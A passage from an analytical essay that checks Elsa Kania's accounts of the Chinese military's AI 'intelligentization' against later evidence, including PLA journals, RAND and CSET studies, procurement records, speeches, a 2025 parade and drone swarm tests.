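Such a rule would most likely appear in the document that the CMC issued in November 2020. Finkelstein uses the PLA's own English title, *Guidelines on Joint Operations of the Chinese People's Liberation Army (Trial)*, and notes that "Outline" would be an equally justifiable translation. The document took effect on 7 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military releases outline to improve joint combat capabilities*, and the CMC ordered all levels of the armed forces to treat it as the basis for joint combat and training.

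China Military Online's *China's guidelines on joint operations aim for future warfare* (2020) quotes Senior Colonel Ren Guoqiang, the defence ministry's spokesman, calling the guidelines the "top-level code of conduct" in the new system of combat doctrine. Trivium China's *CMC issues new guidelines for joint operations* (2020) quotes Fravel as saying that the PLA had changed its operational doctrine only five times since 1949, including this change. By that count, the guidelines began the fifth generation that Kania had been waiting for in 2017.

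Much less is public about the document's contents. According to a *People's Daily* report summarised by the site Chinascope, it unifies ideas about operations, defines responsibilities, and sets principles and procedures for joint command, combat readiness, mobilization and political work. AI isn't on that list. Finkelstein connects the document to the PLA's wish to conduct integrated joint operations in an age of information-centred war, with intelligentized war to follow. This describes the purpose of the reforms but doesn't establish that the document has a chapter on AI.

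A year later, Pollpeter and Kerrigan's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) still described the PLA as "now conceptualizing" a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. The simplest explanation is that the CMC was writing rules for the joint, informatized force it already had, and leaving AI for later regulations or revisions of this one. The label "Trial" is consistent with that, but this is an inference that a leaked chapter could disprove.

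### Why armies change

Kania's article "Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs" appeared in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in May 2021. A revolution in military affairs is a change in technology, organisation and ideas large enough to alter how wars are won. Kania uses the Chinese case to evaluate the main theories of military innovation, which try to explain why large, cautious organisations sometimes change how they fight before a defeat forces them to.

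Some theories explain military change as imitation. Kenneth Waltz argued that competition pushes states to copy whoever is most successful, and João Resende-Santos applied the idea to South American armies, which modelled themselves on European ones between 1870 and 1930. Imitation helps explain where PLA officers looked for ideas. PLA researchers studied Deep Green, and Kania notes that even their talk of humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop came from American debates. Imitation explains the officers' ambition less well, because an army that only copies has to wait for a model. Liu Guozhi wanted to overtake the Americans at a turning point, and Kania accordingly argues that the PLA wants to surpass the US military as well as equal it.

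Other theories focus on causes inside the state. Barry Posen, who studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, argued that armies prefer what they know and that civilian leaders have to push them to change when danger grows. Xi's speech looks like such a push, but Pang Hongliang had already written in *PLA Daily* in January 2016 that an intelligentization revolution was dawning, and the Joint Staff Department had asked for AI in command that August. Xi's earlier instructions, such as a 2014 call for military innovation, were general enough for officers to add their own ideas.

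The sequence fits Stephen Rosen's account somewhat better. He traced innovation to senior officers who develop a new theory of victory and then open careers to younger officers who practise it. Liu and the AMS theorists supply the theory. Evidence that such careers have opened would have to come from promotion records rather than essays in *PLA Daily*. Owen Cote, in a study of the US Navy's ballistic missiles, attributed innovation to rivalry between services instead, and Kania suspected in 2017 that Chinese services would use intelligentization to compete for money.

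Michael Horowitz argues that an army's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the organisation must change to use it. For the PLA, the organisational change looks harder. China can pay for software, but a headquarters gains little from a faster recommendation if three levels of command must still approve it.

Dima Adamsky compared how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to the same information technologies, and attributed the differences to strategic culture, the habits of thought that a country brings to war. Kania similarly expects the Chinese approach to differ from the American one because of the PLA's strategic culture, its organisation and the operations it has to prepare for.

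In 2017 Kania wrote that the two approaches "could" diverge, and by 2021 she thought it "likely". She had more evidence by then, but most of it shows a stronger Chinese commitment to AI rather than a different way of using it. Culture could also explain opposite outcomes, since the same reluctance to delegate could lead to either more automation or less. We can't tell which theory is right from a single country that is still changing, because nobody yet knows the outcome the theory has to explain.

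Kania takes a more definite position in her dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*. She treats strategic culture, civil-military relations, organisational explanations and emulation as rivals to her own theory. She now gives the leading role to ideas about technology in future war, which networks of experts develop in response to guidance from the leadership. That fits the many articles published after October 2017 very well. The AlphaGo workshop and Chen Hanghui's essay are harder to explain this way, because experts were already writing about intelligentization in the spring of 2016, eighteen months before Xi called for it to speed up.

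## 2020 to 2026: checking the writings against other evidence

PLA experts' essays alone can't show how far the PLA has got with intelligentization, whether the experts led Xi towards it or followed him. A colonel's essay about the software that ranks possible strikes on a warship is evidence of attention, meaning that somebody in the PLA is thinking about the idea. A call for the software in a CMC department's own name is evidence of intention, and a tender with a budget and a delivery date is evidence of a funded plan. To establish a working capability, an outsider would need to see a missile battery use the software to pick the right ship in a realistic exercise with decoys and jammed links. Most of Kania's material from 2016 and 2017 is evidence of attention or intention.

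CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* refers readers to the problem of "cheap talk," political scientists' term for statements that speakers can make without giving anything up. An officer gives up nothing by praising intelligentization in *PLA Daily*, whereas the PLA has to spend money to buy software and could lose ships and crews by relying on it in battle.

### Four ways to misread a text

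The most common mistake is to treat an aspiration as a capability. As early as 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. In her Brookings Institution paper *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found "no direct evidence" that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition. She did find systems that came close, such as missiles with automatic target recognition and old tanks that the PLA had reportedly converted to run by remote control or with some autonomy.

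A photograph of such a tank doesn't show whether it drives itself or an operator steers it from a distance, and its maker benefits if people assume it drives itself. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone in the PLA Air Force, called it "highly intelligent". The ability Kania reports in support of this is landing by itself in unexpected conditions. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones in the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". Kania thought he probably meant a product of the company Ziyan, and noted that nothing beyond the company's own marketing confirmed the claim. Repeating Esper's warning without the word "advertised" would therefore present an unconfirmed marketing claim as fact.

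American readers can also mistake American ideas for Chinese ones, and each military can end up citing the other's writing as proof of a threat that it partly inspired itself. Hu Xiaofeng, the NDU war-gaming expert who lectured on DARPA's Deep Green, also co-wrote a 2016 paper on what DARPA's AI programmes could teach about understanding a battlefield. An analyst who met those ideas only in later Chinese articles might report machine-generated battle plans as a Chinese concept. The borrowing continued in 2024, when Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent systems would shorten the "OODA loop", a US Air Force colonel's name for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Kania thought that publicity for the Third Offset might have made China redouble its own efforts, and she advised the Pentagon to be careful about what it announced.

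Some Chinese military disclosures may be deliberate signals. In July 2018 the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, reported that the Chinese military was developing robotic submarines. Kania describes the 912 Project, as the effort is called, as a classified programme "disclosed in English-language reporting". Somebody may have wanted to deter the US Navy or make it prepare for the wrong threat, or an engineer may just have talked to a reporter. Kania warns generally that Chinese disclosures can be misdirection, but she doesn't say which explanation fits the submarines. She is more explicit about a 2016 *China Daily* article in which a missile designer promised cruise missiles with "a very high level of AI and autonomy". Its appearance in English suggested to her that it was meant for Western readers. She expected AI to help submarine crews process sonar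 signals long before it could replace them.

Secrecy causes the opposite error. Kania thought it very likely that PLA capabilities went well beyond what open sources could reveal, and she is surely right that the PLA doesn't publish its best work. But an army can show off its automated warehouses and hide its targeting software, which makes the warehouses look more advanced by comparison in the public record. Relying on her argument is also risky, because an analyst who treats both publicity and silence as signs of progress could never find evidence that the PLA is struggling.

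### Other readers of the same journals

In their 2021 study for CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan worked from articles by Chinese writers, as Kania had, and reached a similar view of what those writers expect. This supports her reading of the texts but does not verify the PLA's progress, because both readings miss whatever the literature leaves out.

In his 2024 study for CSET, Bresnick collected the obstacles to developing and using military AI that Chinese defence experts described in 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Such admissions are better evidence than praise, but they aren't entirely disinterested, since an engineer who complains of poor data may want a grant to collect more. The study supports Kania's description of an army in the early stages of experiment, but weakens her 2017 argument that the PLA, unlike the Soviet army, already had the technology it needed.

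The RAND study is the most useful of these literature reviews because it compares what PLA authors write about with what units report doing. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and news items published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 academic journals and in Chinese news media. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. *PLA Daily* alone printed one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the kill chain.

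Two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed a method they called "order dispatch". A headquarters would publish a live list of targets without choosing the weapons in advance. Software would then compare what each available weapon could do to each target and assign the strikes itself, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. This is a clear and fairly radical idea from people in an operational unit, but it is still only a proposal.

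Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions that units were using AI to manage warehouses, and many accounts of its use in education and simulated training. They found "only conceptual discussions" of faster decisions and of machines that cooperate with one another, and no evidence of concrete applications. So the subjects that PLA authors discuss most have the least public evidence of use. Secrecy or a lack of progress could explain this pattern, and in either case the number of articles on a subject is a poor guide to what the PLA can do.

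Kania expected the Chinese approach to AI to diverge from the American one, and she grew more confident of this between 2017 and 2021. RAND's findings weaken her claim, at least for research topics, though the PLA could still use the same tools differently in a war. Wang and colleagues concluded that the PLA's interests "do not differ markedly" from those of other countries. The differences they did identify were that the PLA hopes to leapfrog the United States and that China trusts its ability to build humanoid robots.

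Kania had also suggested in 2017 that the Party's army might distrust machines that could produce politically embarrassing statements. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article or report specifically about making AI politically reliable, and they suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted in any system it uses. Kania had, however, cited a 2018 article in the Party newspaper *Study Times* on the "political attributes" of military AI. Still, if such distrust were slowing the PLA down, its engineers would probably write about it more.

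The RAND team often had to work from abstracts. It also couldn't judge which articles mattered most, because they were too recent for citation counts to mean much. Little in its sample dealt with the danger that AI might escalate a war. Researchers may be discussing that danger in journals that foreigners can't read.

### What the PLA tried to buy

Procurement records are better evidence of intention than essays, because companies act on them. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of about a fifth, although the study puts it at 16 percent.

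This study adds most to the evidence for Kania's 2017 claims about military-civil fusion, because it counts contracts, whereas she could only identify channels for cooperation. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. However, state companies and defence-linked institutes, the older suppliers, still took eleven of the top fifteen places.

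McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of the supposedly independent companies almost certainly have hidden ties to the state, and they don't know whether the fusion policy brought these companies in. The study doesn't include American contracts, so it can't support Kania's further suggestion that the PLA may be better than the US military at using civilian technology. The sums are tiny compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Including classified contracts might raise them, but outsiders can't say by how much.

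Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which the PLA issues before it chooses a supplier. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. The PLA has a reason to be accurate in these requests that an essayist lacks, because bidders who misunderstand them will build the wrong thing.

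These requests are the best available support for Kania's argument that the PLA wants to use AI in command. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA's distrust of its own officers' judgment may be one reason. But they found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were prototypes. The researchers don't know whether any of the resulting software worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

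### Speeches, a parade and a drone swarm

In his report to the October 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", which was a little more specific than his 2017 clause. In March 2025 he told military delegates to China's legislature to speed up "new quality combat power", a broader phrase that a PLA general explained partly in terms of AI and big data.

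The PLA displayed unmanned forces in Beijing's military parade of September 2025. Wang and colleagues recount that, before the parade, *People's Daily* described three kinds of intelligentization in it: unmanned combat systems, the simulations that the organisers used for rehearsal, and the AI that registered and monitored the equipment. If using simulations to rehearse a parade counts as intelligentization, a rival can learn very little from an official statement that a force is highly intelligentized.

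In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested their control software on real drones, and that one operator could manage more than 200. The drones flew in formation and divided up tasks such as scouting several targets at once. The broadcast, which came after the period that RAND's literature review covers, is evidence that work on cooperating machines has moved beyond theory, but weaker evidence that the PLA could use a swarm in war. Civilian drone shows already fly larger formations along planned routes, so the number of aircraft matters less than whether they can reassign tasks by themselves when an enemy jams their links or shoots some down. Wang and colleagues consider swarms an area of active development, not a mature capability.

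### Kania's view in 2025

By 2025 Kania was writing about systems as well as concepts. *Command Confrontation*, her June paper for the NATO project, traces Chinese command technology back to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai approved a pilot project in the missile force. The CMC extended the work to the whole PLA in 1978. The first systems were fragmented and shared information badly, and the PLA began to put more emphasis on common standards only in the early 2000s. The PLA thus took about three decades to move from a pilot to a serious effort to connect its systems. If AI follows a similar course, the lack of a finished system ten years after AlphaGo is unsurprising.

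For the AI period, Kania describes "War Skull", a family of decision-support systems from the National University of Defense Technology. Developers tested such systems in war games, and the PLA has reportedly begun to move them into operational use. She also lists command software that the state electronics company CETC exhibited at the Zhuhai air show in 2018 and 2024. Most of this evidence comes from developers or exhibitors and has the usual weaknesses of such sources. Kania concedes that progress is hard to judge from public information, but she is almost certain that the actual work goes beyond what has been exhibited.

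She was more guarded that July in an interview with Minnich (2025), published in *China's Military Bet on the Future*. "There's hype, yes—but also real progress," she said, with the truth "somewhere in the middle" and varying by domain and technology. Her point about variation is more useful than the midpoint, because the evidence does differ by field. Units say they already use AI in warehouses, researchers have flown swarms in tests, and the PLA is looking to buy decision software. On the public evidence, software that speeds up the whole kill chain is still only an idea.

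Kania changed her position most on command. In 2020 she wrote that Chinese leaders, who prized centralized control, might be disinclined to give it up "to individual humans, let alone machines". Her dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, disputes the common expectation that a Party-controlled army must be rigid. It describes a system that leaders can control from the centre, within certain limits, while allowing more initiative and decentralized fighting. They adjust the balance according to the risks and benefits at each level of war. On this view, Xi can keep decisions about nuclear weapons to himself while a brigade commander who has lost contact with headquarters acts alone.

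Solid evidence shows that the PLA's command structure has changed. Since 2016 the PLA has run permanent joint headquarters in its theater commands, whereas it previously set up such headquarters only in wartime. The evidence that commanders show initiative is weaker. Kania cites a 2024 *PLA Daily* article about making full use of frontline commanders' initiative, but the PLA often publishes such articles to call for what it lacks. Since 2015 China's leaders have complained of the "five incapables": some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Kania sees real improvement, but she notes that PLA commentators still don't consider the problem fully solved. Because the PLA distrusts its officers this much, it may buy decision software to supervise them more closely.

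### Influence or echo

The dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, also offers a theory of why military writing is worth reading. In Kania's account, leaders set general priorities. Strategists, officers and scientists then study foreign armies and new technology, debate what they mean for war, and spread the resulting concepts among themselves. These shared ideas reshape command structures, systems and training. Kania calls the process "ideation". If she is right, journal articles can be part of how the PLA reaches decisions, and foreigners who read enough of them can anticipate changes. If military writers only repeat the leadership's views, their articles add little to what the leaders' speeches already show.

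Both accounts predict a speech, then a wave of articles, then a change in the army, because Xi could have ordered both the articles and the change. The order of events therefore can't settle which account is right, and the content of the articles is a better test. A text probably had influence if it contained a specific idea that was missing from the leaders' guidance and later appeared in a regulation, an organisation or a purchase.

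Decision-support software comes close to showing that the writings influenced what the PLA bought. PLA writers wanted AI in command before Xi endorsed intelligentization, and by 2023 the PLA was asking companies to build it. But the Americans had the idea first, so a procurement officer could have got it from reading about Deep Green or Project Maven instead of *China Military Science*.

By contrast, no public rule or purchase shows that the PLA has acted on Chen Hanghui's idea of a battlefield singularity. The theory can attribute this to leaders judging the risks too high, but had the PLA acted, it could equally attribute that to leaders judging the benefits higher still. The theory can't predict anything without a way to measure those risks and benefits before leaders decide.

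The case chapters of *China's Command Revolution* examine changes that took place. That is a reasonable way to explain those changes, but anyone using journals to forecast also has to count the ideas that appeared in them and were never adopted. Wang and colleagues leave open how often concepts from PLA publications are deployed and whether the research is a reliable early sign of what the PLA will field.

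In January 2022 two authors warned in *PLA Daily* of a "cocoon room effect", in which software keeps showing a commander the kind of information he has already favoured until he loses sight of everything else. Kania cites the article, and Wang and colleagues found the same worry in PLA news articles two years later. The warning runs counter to the official enthusiasm for AI, so the two are unlikely to have been copying a slogan. The idea would make a good test, because if the PLA began to require planning software that shows commanders the options it rejected and the reports it ignored, that would be hard to explain as repetition of Xi's words.
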